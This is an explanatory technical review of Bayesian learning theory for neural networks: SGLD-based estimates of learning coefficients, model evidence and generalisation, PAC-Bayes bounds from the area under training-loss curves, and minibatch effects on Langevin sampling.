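In a quadratic bowl, the average cost of a sample is Tp/2 above the minimum. The general version has Λ in place of p/2. When m = 1, the amount of parameter space with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(Λ−1), and weighting it by exp(−Nε/T) gives an average excess loss of ΛT/N. Turning this around gives the estimator of Lau and colleagues. If w* are the trained weights and the average runs over samples near them,

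estimate of Λ = (N/T) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The estimate is small if random movement around w* barely raises the loss.

The temperature is log N, not 1. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that the average summed loss at this temperature has the same expansion as −log evidence, even for singular models. A run at one temperature can therefore replace an integral that otherwise takes a great deal of computation. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), the average summed loss at temperature T is N L(w₀) + ΛT plus a random term proportional to √T. The random term depends on the training set, so a longer run won't remove it, but it shrinks relative to ΛT as T rises. With 50,000 examples, T is about 10.8, and the multiplier on the mean loss is about 4,600.

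Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate for the crossing lines is too low at realistic N. With the uniform prior on the square and N = 10,000, it is 0.38, while Λ is 0.5. The error comes from the multiplicity and shrinks only as 1/log N.

To keep the chain near w*, Lau and colleagues add a spring, a penalty (g/2)‖w − w*‖² in the exponent. Their update is

w ← w − (η/2) [ (N/T) ∇L(w) + g (w − w*) ] + √η ξ

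with L estimated on a minibatch. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm with a step of η/2 and noisy gradients, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics or SGLD. The spring affects the answer. In a quadratic bowl, it plays the part of the prior in MacKay's effective number of parameters, and the estimator returns half that number. At T = 10 and g = 1, a direction in which the summed loss has curvature 10 therefore counts for a quarter, not a half. A stiff spring hides weakly determined directions, and a loose one lets the chain wander into another region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable g, the spring gives the same coefficient as a hard-edged ball, but they have not proved it.

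They consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't reach its long-run distribution and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. For deep linear networks, they used η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps with about 1,000 parameters, and η = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps with 100 million. They kept only the last tenth of each run.

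Since no one knows the right answer for a typical network, users of the method rely on diagnostics:

- Lau and colleagues compute the Metropolis acceptance probability for about one step in twenty, without rejecting anything, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too coarse. (Their text has the adjustments the wrong way round and advises larger steps in that case.)
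- The loss must rise from its starting value and then become truly flat. A slow upward slope can mean that the estimate is still much too low.
- *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also rejects settings if the loss spikes, if successive values are strongly correlated, or if independent chains level off at different heights.
- A negative estimate means that the chain has found a lower loss than it started with. In a toy network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a badly chosen step size let chains drop into a different, lower-loss state. Smaller steps helped but required longer runs.

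### A benchmark with known answers

Deep linear networks multiply an input by several weight matrices, one after another, with no nonlinearity in between. They can compute only what a single matrix can, but their set of optimal parameters is complicated, and the crossing lines are the smallest example. Mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients exactly, so one can check a sampler's estimates against the exact values.

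Hitchcock and Hoogland used this to build a benchmark with two kinds of optimal parameters. "Special" points are the most degenerate ones, where many branches of the optimal set meet, as at the origin in the two-parameter model. "Generic" points are arbitrary optimal parameters and are usually less degenerate. Lau and colleagues had already tested SGLD on such networks at randomly chosen optimal parameters, but they knew only the smallest coefficient on the whole optimal set, which is a lower bound for the coefficient at any particular point. The new benchmark uses the exact coefficient at each point.

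The special networks had about 100,000 to 100 million parameters and up to 40 layers. The generic ones had at most about 10,000 parameters, because computing their exact coefficients becomes infeasible beyond that. For each setting, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 learning problems and ran one chain on each. Each chain took 50,000 steps on a million examples in minibatches of 500, at T = log N ≈ 13.8 and g = 1, and they discarded the first 90% of the steps.

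They compared five samplers. RMSProp-SGLD divides each weight's step size by the recent typical size of its gradient. Adam-SGLD also averages recent gradients. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds momentum with a friction that adjusts itself.

| Sampler | Small networks, generic points | Small networks, special points | Networks of 1 to 100 million, special points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, widely scattered | Right on average only where many runs overflow |
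| RMSProp-SGLD | Too high | Slightly too high | Best, along with Adam-SGLD |
| Adam-SGLD | Too high | Slightly too high | Best, along with RMSProp-SGLD |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, more scattered | Less accurate and more sensitive to step size |

Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, so they differed mostly in how easy it was to find that step size without knowing the answer. The two adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks in the correct order more reliably. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD fails conspicuously, with estimates that jump to orders of magnitude above p/2, the highest possible value, while Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually and without an obvious sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore recommend RMSProp-SGLD. They have no explanation for its overestimates at generic points, and nobody knows whether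 these persist in large networks, since the generic test stops at 10,000 parameters.

Plain SGLD overflows because the valley gets steeper as w₁ moves along its flat floor. In the two-parameter model, the curvature across the valley is (N/T)w₁², which grows without limit. With N = 10,000, T = log N and η = 0.0005, the update becomes unstable once |w₁| exceeds about 2.7. A spring with g = 1 makes such values rare but doesn't prevent them, and one is enough to ruin a run. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that for a network of several layers the loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. Its gradient therefore grows faster than linearly, and the standard convergence theorems for SGLD do not apply. Some known results even imply divergence from the full posterior. Why local sampling works as well as it does remains, in their words, "an open theoretical problem".

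Deep linear networks are also an easy test for a sampler. Their Λ is always half the number of directions that lead out of the optimal set nearby, whereas in other models it can be lower. They therefore can't test how well a sampler handles a minimum such as that of w₁²w₂⁴, where half that number is 1/2 but Λ is 1/4.

### Larger networks

For ordinary networks the true coefficients are unknown, so researchers compare estimates with other quantities, such as test accuracy. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks had reached zero training loss, so the loss could not distinguish them. Because all estimates in a comparison used the same sampler settings, their ranking is more trustworthy than their values.

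Urdshals and colleagues estimated coefficients for the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with larger estimates needed finer rounding. Over a chosen range of training checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relation between the estimate and the number of rounding levels with an R² of 0.98. The theory instead predicts a straight line for the logarithm of that number, which is the number of bits per weight. The result is good evidence that the estimates track a real property of the models, but weaker evidence for the formula. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to sampler settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations. In later applied work, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling on a reward model with 9 billion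 parameters.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) sampled Pythia-1B at 154 training checkpoints, one component (an attention head or a feedforward block) at a time. SGLD chains with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A chain that does this is not sampling the neighbourhood of the trained weights, even if its loss trace looks normal. When the spring pulling the weights back to their trained values was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior.

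Ji and colleagues drew random displacements of the weights, discarded any that noticeably changed the predictions, and reweighted the rest by their loss. When they moved weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss matched the quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. At somewhat larger displacements, the first correction to the quadratic was still tiny. Near these trained weights, the loss is thus a quadratic valley with a very wide range of curvatures.

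In such a valley the estimate is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, which depends on the temperature. Ji and colleagues found no gap in the range of curvatures, so the count has no natural cutoff. Once the inverse temperature was high enough, a further hundredfold increase multiplied the estimate by about 16, whereas a true learning coefficient would have stayed the same.

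## True labels and random labels: does large evidence go with low test error?

Watanabe's theory connects large evidence with low test error, but only in the limit of infinite data and for models that can represent the true distribution. Experiments are needed to tell whether the connection holds at realistic dataset sizes. A linear classifier is the easiest test case because its loss has a single minimum and the Laplace approximation is fairly safe.

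### Eight hundred zeros and ones

Smith and Le wanted to explain a puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised in 2016. Deep networks that generalise well from true labels can also fit random labels perfectly, so a low training loss does not show that a network will do well on new images. Smith and Le reproduced the puzzle with their logistic regression on 800 MNIST zeros and ones.

Smith and Le tested the model on 10,000 further images. One task used the correct labels, and the other used random labels for both the training and test sets. For each strength of weight decay λ, they minimised the cost, measured the test cross-entropy of the minimiser, and estimated the evidence from the training set alone. Their baseline was a model without parameters that gives each label a probability of one half. Its evidence is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁵⁵⁵.

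| Weight decay | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Evidence far below the baseline, test cross-entropy high | Evidence far below the baseline, test cross-entropy extremely high |
| Moderate | Evidence far above the baseline, test cross-entropy below log 2 | Evidence below the baseline, test cross-entropy falling towards log 2 |
| Very strong | Evidence and test cross-entropy both return to the baseline | Evidence still below the baseline, test cross-entropy about log 2 |

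With true labels, the evidence was highest at the weight decay that gave the lowest test cross-entropy. With random labels, the evidence was below the baseline at every weight decay. The evidence is computed without test data, so here it could be used without such data both to choose the best weight decay and to distinguish the task the model could learn from the one it could not.

Large evidence goes with low test cross-entropy, not with a low error rate. With weak weight decay, the evidence was far below that of guessing, yet the classifier got most test images right, and stronger weight decay did not significantly improve its accuracy. Under a weak prior, most classifiers have huge weights and give nearly every image a probability close to 0 or 1. Most of them therefore make confident mistakes on the training labels, which makes the evidence tiny. The minimiser also has large weights,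 so its few mistakes on test images add a lot to its cross-entropy.

The experiment also compares different models, because each λ is a different prior, and each model has only one basin. Smith and Le's claim about sampling concerns many basins under one prior, so the result is only an analogy for that claim.

### Predicting the labels one at a time

There is a simple reason to expect the evidence to track prediction. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of all the training labels is a product with one factor per example:

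P(D) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, D₁) × … × P(y_N | x_N, D_(N−1))

where Dᵢ stands for the first i examples. Each factor is the probability that the posterior average, computed from the earlier examples only, gives to the next label. So the negative log evidence is the total log loss of a learner that has to predict every label before seeing it. Each training example serves once as a test example.

Suppose such a learner guesses on the first 20 of Smith and Le's images and then has an average loss of 0.02 on the other 780. Its total loss is 13.9 + 15.6, or about 30, so the evidence is about e⁻³⁰. Guessing on all 800 images would give a total loss of 555.

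With random labels no learner can predict the next label better than chance, which explains why the evidence stayed below the baseline. For fixed images, a model's evidence is a probability distribution over all 2⁸⁰⁰ possible labellings, so it sums to one and averages 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, the baseline. At most one labelling in K can therefore have evidence at least K times the baseline. Random labels would give evidence e¹⁰⁰ times the baseline with probability at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, however many parameters the model has.

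The product also gives the test loss. After N training examples, the expected loss of the posterior average on a new example equals the increase in the expected negative log evidence when one more example is added. Watanabe's formula for the negative log evidence includes the term Λ log N, which grows by about Λ/N per example, and his result for the generalisation error follows from this.

Large evidence is a more reliable sign of low test error than small evidence is of high test error. If the negative log evidence per example is small, the learner's average loss over the whole sequence was small, and its loss at the end was usually smaller still, because more data normally helps. But a learner with small evidence may have done badly only on the first few examples, and its predictions after all N may be excellent.

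### When the evidence ranks models wrongly

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues make this objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The evidence is the probability that the prior would generate the training data, but someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well its posterior predicts new data. The evidence is also a product of successive predictive probabilities, in which early predictions count as much as late ones, although only the late ones resemble the predictions a trained model makes.

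The simplest case is a Gaussian with an unknown mean. Once the prior on the mean is wide enough, widening it further barely changes the posterior or its predictions, but each tenfold widening cuts the evidence by a factor of ten. With 50 well-determined parameters, widening every prior tenfold lowers the log evidence by 115 and hardly changes the test error.

Lotfi and colleagues also construct a case in which the worse model has the larger evidence. They generate curves from a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies from 1 to 9, where the coefficients at frequency d have a standard deviation of 1/d². They fit 100 noisy points with two models, one with all nine frequencies and the other with only the first three. Both models have a prior of standard deviation 1 on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fits the true curve much better, and from about 50 points onwards it also predicts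 the next point better. But its log evidence is 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. (Both are positive because the targets are continuous and a probability density can exceed one.) The larger model predicts the first points so poorly that its evidence does not overtake the smaller model's until there are 297 points.

If the two models had equal prior probability and a posterior sampler could move between them, then at 100 points all but about one sample in 65 billion would come from the model that predicts worse. The sampler would favour large evidence, as Smith and Le claim, but this would not lead to lower test error.

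The cause is the prior, whose standard deviation of 1 is far too wide for the ninth frequency, where the true coefficients are about 0.01. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior of 1/d², it had the higher evidence and predicted well at every sample size. So the best model had the highest evidence once the right prior was among the candidates, but for a neural network nobody knows the right prior on the weights.

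Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by their evidence, as an earlier study had recommended. At a weight-decay strength λ of 100, networks with larger evidence had higher test accuracy. As λ fell to 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation turned negative and kept falling, while the accuracies barely changed. Choosing λ to maximise the evidence restored a positive correlation over all 25 networks, but among the plain convolutional networks alone it stayed negative unless each layer had its own λ. Some of the failure may come from the Laplace approximation used throughout, which penalises every additional parameter heavily, and not from the evidence itself. Consistent with the results for tuned λ, the relation in Smith and Le's experiment held at the λ where the evidence is largest.

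Maximising the evidence does not prevent overfitting either. If the set of candidate priors is flexible enough, it includes one concentrated on a function that happens to fit the training data. Lotfi and colleagues use a small neural network as the mean of a prior and train it to maximise the evidence. The resulting model makes poor, overconfident predictions away from the training points.

Their partial remedy is to drop the early factors from the product, which leaves the probability of the later examples under the posterior from the earlier ones. In the example with sines and cosines, conditioning on 85 points gives 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the three-frequency one, which ranks them correctly. Over the 25 networks, this conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at every λ. Lotfi and colleagues repeated the test for convolutional networks with SGLD samples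 at T = 1 and found the same relation, except in the largest networks, whose predictions were overconfident.

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, an ICLR Blogposts reply to Lotfi and colleagues, distinguishes two faults a model can have. Its best achievable loss may be high because no setting of its parameters matches the truth, or it may learn slowly because its prior fits the data badly. The negative log evidence is the area under the learning curve, which plots loss on the next example against the number of examples seen. If the model with the lower final loss learns more slowly than another, their learning curves cross, and the area can rank the models in the wrong order. With unlimited data, the final loss dominates the area and the ranking becomes correct, but for a neural network this may take an impractically large dataset.

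The reply is also sceptical of the remedy, which it considers close to cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). In a toy linear regression with 64 features and 500 examples, the evidence did not identify the best of three models. The conditional evidence, with half of the data held back, identified the best model only after about 400 examples. ICLR Blogposts concludes that no single criterion is best for every purpose.

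### From evidence to a bound on test error

Ranking models is harder than guaranteeing that one of them has a low test error. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds are a family of theorems that provide such guarantees. They apply to a classifier whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The bound depends on how much Q differs from a prior fixed in advance.

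The proof has three steps.

- For a single parameter setting, fixed before the data arrive, the training error is the average of N independent coin flips whose mean is the test error. Large gaps between the two are exponentially unlikely. To measure a gap, one uses the relative entropy between two coins, κ(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The expected value of exp(Nκ) is at most 2√N.
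- The same holds on average over the prior. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of exp(Nκ) is then at most 2√N/δ with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training set.
- For any function F, the average of F under Q is at most KL(Q, prior) plus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(F). Taking F = Nκ moves the statement from the prior to Q.

Since κ is convex, the result also holds for the average errors under Q:

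κ(training error, test error) ≤ [KL(Q, prior) + log(2√N/δ)] / N

With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term in the bracket is 9.8. A distribution Q whose networks make no training errors has a test error of at most 5% if its KL divergence from the prior is no more than 400. If the networks fit 8,000 random two-class labels perfectly, their true error is one half, so with 99% probability the KL divergence must be at least about 5,500. This is about log 2 per example, the same amount as in the argument about evidence.

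When Q is a posterior at inverse temperature β, the KL divergence is closely related to the evidence. Let Z_β be the prior average of exp(−βL(w)), where L is the mean training loss. With cross-entropy and β = N, this is the evidence. The posterior density relative to the prior is exp(−βL)/Z_β, and taking the average of its logarithm gives

−log Z_β = β × (average training loss of the samples) + KL(posterior, prior)

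Large evidence therefore means that posterior samples fit the training data well and that the posterior has a small KL divergence from the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound is small when both conditions hold. The bound is only an upper limit, so a posterior with a large KL divergence may still predict well, as with Lotfi and colleagues' wide priors.

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, turns this into a statement about volume for a single posterior sample. Let V(ℓ) be the fraction of the prior with training loss at most ℓ. Since Z_β is at least V(ℓ)e^(−βℓ), the negative log evidence is at most βℓ + log(1/V(ℓ)) for any ℓ. The resulting bound guarantees better generalisation when the total volume of parameters that fit about as well as the sample, or better, is large. This volume includes all basins, so a sample from a narrow basin has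 the same guarantee as one from a wide basin if their training losses are equal.

Maurer estimates that a fraction of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of the prior volume is enough for a test error of about 1% from 10,000 examples at β = 100,000. That is a modest requirement for a network, but such a fraction is too small to measure by drawing parameters from the prior, and Maurer concedes that the bound seems impossible to compute.

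### The area under the training curve

A sampler that runs at several temperatures can measure the evidence without finding that tiny volume directly. Differentiate −log Z_β with respect to β. Since Z_β is the prior average of exp(−βL), the derivative is the prior average of L exp(−βL) divided by Z_β, which is the mean training loss of posterior samples at inverse temperature β. At β = 0 the posterior is the prior and −log Z₀ = 0. Integrating from 0 gives

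−log Z_β = ∫₀^β (mean training loss at inverse temperature γ) dγ

The negative log evidence is the area under the curve of mean training loss against inverse temperature. The slope of this curve is minus the variance of the loss among the samples, so the curve never rises. The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is the part of the area above the curve's final height.

One can check the identity in a quadratic bowl. Let the mean loss have curvature c along one direction, with a minimum of zero at the centre of the prior. Samples at inverse temperature γ have variance 1/(γc + λ) and a mean loss of ½c/(γc + λ). The area up to β is

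½ log((βc + λ)/λ)

At β = N, the total curvature a of the cost is Nc + λ. The area is ½ log(a/λ), which is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor √(λ/a). In a degenerate valley, the mean excess loss falls as Λ/γ, so the area grows as Λ log β, which agrees with Watanabe's formula.

Physicists have long used this identity. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, combine it with the PAC-Bayes theorem to get a bound on test error that depends only on training errors. At low temperature, a large network fits both true and random labels, so its training error there doesn't distinguish them. At high temperature, noise prevents fine-tuning, and the loss drops much sooner on true labels than on random ones as the temperature falls. The area under the loss curve is therefore smaller for true labels, and so is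 the bound on their test error, even at temperatures where both training errors are close to zero.

### Networks across temperatures

Maurer and colleagues tested this on two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9) and CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). They trained on 8,000 examples with SGLD, once with true labels and once with random ones, at β = 0 and at values doubling from 500 to 64,000. Since T = N/β, the Bayesian temperature T = 1 corresponds to β = 8,000, and the coldest run had T = 1/8. The loss was a bounded version of cross-entropy, so even the run at T = 1 does not target the exact Bayesian posterior.

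In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the training error on the true MNIST labels fell from 50% at β = 0 to 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. On CIFAR-10 the training error fell more slowly at first, and the bound was looser. With random labels the network reached a training error of about 10% or less at β = 64,000, so it could memorise most of them.

The area they measured is approximate because, with step sizes of 0.005 to 0.01 for the mean loss, the samples come from a distribution that differs from the posterior. A rigorous bound would have to add the KL divergence between the two. Their smallest network has 392,500 weights. For a network of that size, even under generous assumptions about the constants, the best theorem, by Vempala and Wibisono, would require step sizes of the order of 10⁻⁷ to distinguish a posterior at β from one at 2β. Runs with such small steps would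 take far too long.

They therefore calibrated the bound with the random labels, whose true error rate is known to be one half. They chose the smallest factor r for which putting r times the area for random labels into the PAC-Bayes formula gives a bound of at least 50% at every temperature. Then they multiplied the area for the true labels by the same r. This procedure uses no test data, but it assumes that the sampler's errors distort both areas in the same proportion and that the PAC-Bayes inequality is nearly tight for random labels. The value of r was 0.77 for the two-layer network on MNIST and 0.89 for the one on CIFAR-10.

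The table shows the results at β = 64,000, with the test error of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for comparison.

| Data and network | Factor r | Test error of SGLD | Calibrated bound | Test error of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 5.5% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 0.08 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
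| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 17.2% | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 17.8% | 28.1% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 0.18 | 9.0% | 20.3% | 9.3% |

The bound was above the SGLD test error in every case. It ranked the three networks correctly on both datasets, even at β = 1,000. Three networks per dataset is a small sample, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the Laplace evidence could not reliably produce such a ranking.

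There are two reasons to expect a factor below one. First, large steps spread the samples too widely and raise their loss, as in the quadratic bowl. Second, Maurer and colleagues approximate the area by strips whose height is the loss at the left edge, which overestimates the area because the curve falls. Where the loss falls as 1/β, a strip from β to 2β is 44% too large even with perfect samples.

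The small factors are harder to accept. If LeNet-5 had almost no training errors at β = 64,000, its bound without the factor of 0.08 would be about 37% instead of 3.8%. The bound for the two-layer network on MNIST would rise only from 8.6% to about 11%. So the tightest bound in the table depends most on the calibration.

Maurer and colleagues repeated the two-layer experiments with ten random seeds and got mean factors of 0.75 on MNIST and 0.84 on CIFAR-10, each with a spread of 0.02. This shows that the factor is reproducible, but it doesn't show that true and random labels share it. Their theoretical argument is for Bayesian linear regression as β goes to infinity, where the part of the KL divergence that depends on the labels stays constant while the rest grows as log β. In that limit, the areas for true and random labels become equal to leading order, so the argument covers only the case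 in which the area no longer distinguishes them. They describe the tightness of the calibrated bounds as a purely experimental finding.

On the full MNIST dataset with all ten digits, a fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%. A convolutional network had 1.8% and 20.3%. The best earlier bounds with a prior fixed in advance, from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), were 31.6% and 21.7%, for networks with test errors of 9.2% and 5.1%. Those bounds needed a special training objective but no calibration. A bound seven to eleven times the actual error shows that the network has learnt something, since guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%, but it is of little use for deciding which of two good networks is better.

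The last column of the table bears on whether a sample has a lower test error than the minimiser, with SGD standing in for the minimiser. SGD had a lower test error than SGLD in all four fully connected networks, and the errors were about equal in the two convolutional networks. The SGLD runs were probably too short and too coarse to count as posterior samples, so these results are weak evidence about the posterior itself, but they don't support the idea that a single noisy sample usually does better.

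### A bound that holds at any moment

The area identity applies to a sampler that has converged. The argument by Harel and colleagues doesn't require convergence. It uses the fact that, in any random process without memory, the KL divergence between the current distribution and the long-run distribution never increases, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics.

Suppose that the sampler starts from the prior, and let L₀ be the mean training loss there. At time t, the KL divergence between the current distribution and the prior is

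KL(current, posterior) − β × (current mean loss) − log Z_β

By the second law, the first term is at most its starting value, KL(prior, posterior), which equals βL₀ + log Z_β. The two log Z_β terms cancel, so the divergence is at most βL₀. Since κ(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², the PAC-Bayes theorem gives the bound on the gap between test and training error quoted at the start, √((βL₀ + log(1/δ))/2N).

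In the plot of loss against inverse temperature, βL₀ is the area of a rectangle of width β and height L₀. Maurer and colleagues use only the area under the curve. The rectangle is almost the same for true and random labels, so a bound based on it has to cover the worst case and cannot be informative at temperatures where the network can memorise random labels.

For a two-class problem, this gives the gap of 0.59 at T = 1, which guarantees nothing. Without the small term in δ, the gap is √(log 2/2T), so a gap of 0.1 needs T = 50 log 2, or about 35, which is β = 230 with 8,000 examples. In the MNIST experiment, the training error was still 17% at β = 500, so at β = 230 the bound on the test error would be above 27%. Reducing the noise by raising β to 1,000 hardly helps, because the training error is 10% and the gap about 21%, for a total of 31%. The calibrated bound of Maurer and colleagues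 at the same β was 17.7%.

One can calculate the rectangle before training starts, without calibrating it, estimating the area or assuming that the sampler has converged. It does require the posterior to be exactly the sampler's long-run distribution, which is true for infinitesimal steps or with a Metropolis test but not for SGLD. Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the training error plus the gap stayed below 50% on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and on a parity problem, though they describe the bounds as not very tight.

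Maurer and colleagues combine the two results. Let ρ be the current KL divergence from the posterior as a fraction of its starting value. If the sampler starts from the prior, the divergence of the current distribution from the prior is at most

ρ × (rectangle) + (1 − ρ) × (area under the curve)

At the start, ρ is 1 and the bound is the same as that of Harel and colleagues. As the sampler converges, ρ falls to 0, leaving only the area in the bound. For a real network ρ is unknown, and the barriers between basins can keep it above 0 for longer than any feasible run.

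Neither bound implies that noise lowers the test error, since the gap between training and test error can also narrow because the training error rises. In linear regression, Harel and colleagues find that noise barely affects either error as long as β is much larger than the number of parameters, and that the gap is small as long as β is much smaller than N. In their small experiments with networks, a little noise narrowed the gap without significantly harming the test error. On data that no model can learn, noise keeps the training error high instead of letting the network memorise the labels and appear to classify well.

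## A small network trained on minibatches: is ordinary training a posterior sampler?

Almost everyone trains large networks on minibatches, so the gradients are noisy even before a Langevin sampler adds its own noise. The minibatch noise makes the sampler run above its intended temperature. It also raises the possibility that ordinary training already draws something like posterior samples.

### Langevin dynamics on minibatches

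Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced SGLD, the sampler behind most of the learning-coefficient estimates and PAC-Bayes experiments above. Let ε now stand for the learning rate, so that h = ε/N, and let ĝ be an estimate of the cost gradient from B random examples. The sum over the B examples is scaled up by N/B, and the weight-decay term is exact. At T = 1 the update is

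w ← w − (ε/N) ĝ + √(2ε/N) ξ

This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm with ĝ in place of the full gradient. Welling and Teh shrink the learning rate during the run so that its sum over all steps is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite. The second condition comes from optimisation, where it makes the parameters settle at a minimum. Sampling doesn't require it, and the k^(−1/3) schedule from the section on finite steps violates it.

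The method depends on how the two sources of noise compare. Let s² be the variance, along one direction, of the loss gradient of a single example. The mean over B examples has variance s²/B, so the minibatch adds ε²s²/B to the variance of each step. The injected noise adds 2ε/N. The ratio of the first to the second is

εNs²/(2B)

The ratio is proportional to ε, so the minibatch noise eventually becomes negligible as the learning rate shrinks. Early in the run, minibatch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Later, the injected noise dominates and the algorithm becomes Langevin dynamics. Welling and Teh recommend collecting samples only once the ratio is well below one in the noisiest direction.

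They tested this on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. After a million steps with one example per minibatch, the samples closely matched the posterior, and the changeover between the two phases was visible. In a logistic regression on 32,561 examples, test accuracy levelled off within one pass through the data. That is a good result for an optimiser, but it doesn't show whether the later samples came from the posterior.

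### Why the sampler runs too hot

In a quadratic bowl, the two kinds of noise add up. Apart from the discretisation bias, the samples along each direction have an effective temperature of

1 + εNs²/(2B)

If the model's predicted probabilities are correct, s² equals the curvature c of the mean loss along the same direction, by a standard identity for log-likelihoods. The excess temperature is then εcN/(2B). Finite steps alone give an excess of only about εc/2, so minibatches multiply the error by N/B.

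With 50,000 examples, batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and a direction with c = 1, finite steps raise the temperature by 5%, but minibatch noise raises it from 1 to 26. Reducing the excess from minibatch noise to 5% would require a learning rate of 0.0002, which is 500 times smaller. The chain would then need 5,000 steps, or ten passes through the data, to relax in this direction. The full-batch algorithm with a learning rate of 0.1 also needs ten passes, since it takes ten steps and each uses all the data.

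Minibatches therefore save a lot of computation while the chain approaches the posterior, but none once it gets there. Welling and Teh reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. At step sizes where the injected noise dominates, crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/B steps, or one pass through the data, and they concede that the method is "not a silver bullet". Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) argue in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that no sampler of this kind can produce more than one effectively independent sample per pass, at least when the loss is quadratic.

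People who run SGLD on networks usually can't use learning rates this small, because the chain would move too little in the computing time they have. They fix the rate at a larger value, and the chain samples at a higher temperature than they report.

### Removing the extra heat

Measuring the minibatch noise and injecting only the remainder, 2ε/N − ε²s²/B, fixes this only if the ratio above is below one. Otherwise the minibatch noise alone exceeds the required total. Noise in different parameters is also correlated, and for a million parameters the table of correlations would have 10¹² entries.

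Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, use a sampler with momentum that requires measuring only the variance of each parameter's gradient. They give each parameter a fictitious mass, which is larger for parameters with noisier gradients and makes them move more slowly. They choose the masses so that minibatch noise makes up only a small fraction of the total noise, about 3% in their validation runs, and its correlations no longer matter. They then inject the rest of the noise.

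They compared this "pseudo-Langevin" sampler with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses full gradients and a Metropolis test and is therefore exact if run long enough. On a network with 11,160 parameters, the two samplers' average loss, weight norm and training error agreed to about 2%. With a million parameters, hybrid Monte Carlo barely moved from its starting point, so there was no exact result to compare against.

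The larger network can also be used to test whether samples beat minimisers. The inputs were random strings of 100 signs in ten classes, corrupted so that about 10% of them resembled the wrong class more than their own. Zambon and colleagues applied the temperature to the mean loss, so we multiply it by their number of training examples, five million, to compare it with T here. The average loss jumped at T ≈ 1.

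| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Samples at T ≈ 0.5 | 17% |
| Samples at T from 1 to 5 | about 11.3% |
| Adam optimiser, stopped at its best point | 11.2% |
| Adam optimiser, left running | rises markedly |

The cold samples had a training error of 1.4%, so they had memorised most of the misleading examples. Samples at T = 1 and above did not fit them. Here a single posterior sample does beat networks with lower loss, as Smith and Le's explanation predicts. It matches the optimiser only when a validation set is used to decide when to stop training.

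The special role of T = 1 did not carry over to real images. On Fashion-MNIST, with each image reduced to 100 binary features, the test error stayed at about 20% over a tenfold range of temperatures. With at most 60,000 training examples, this range corresponds to T between 0.003 and 0.03. These very cold posteriors didn't overfit, perhaps because the weight decay was much stronger relative to the temperature.

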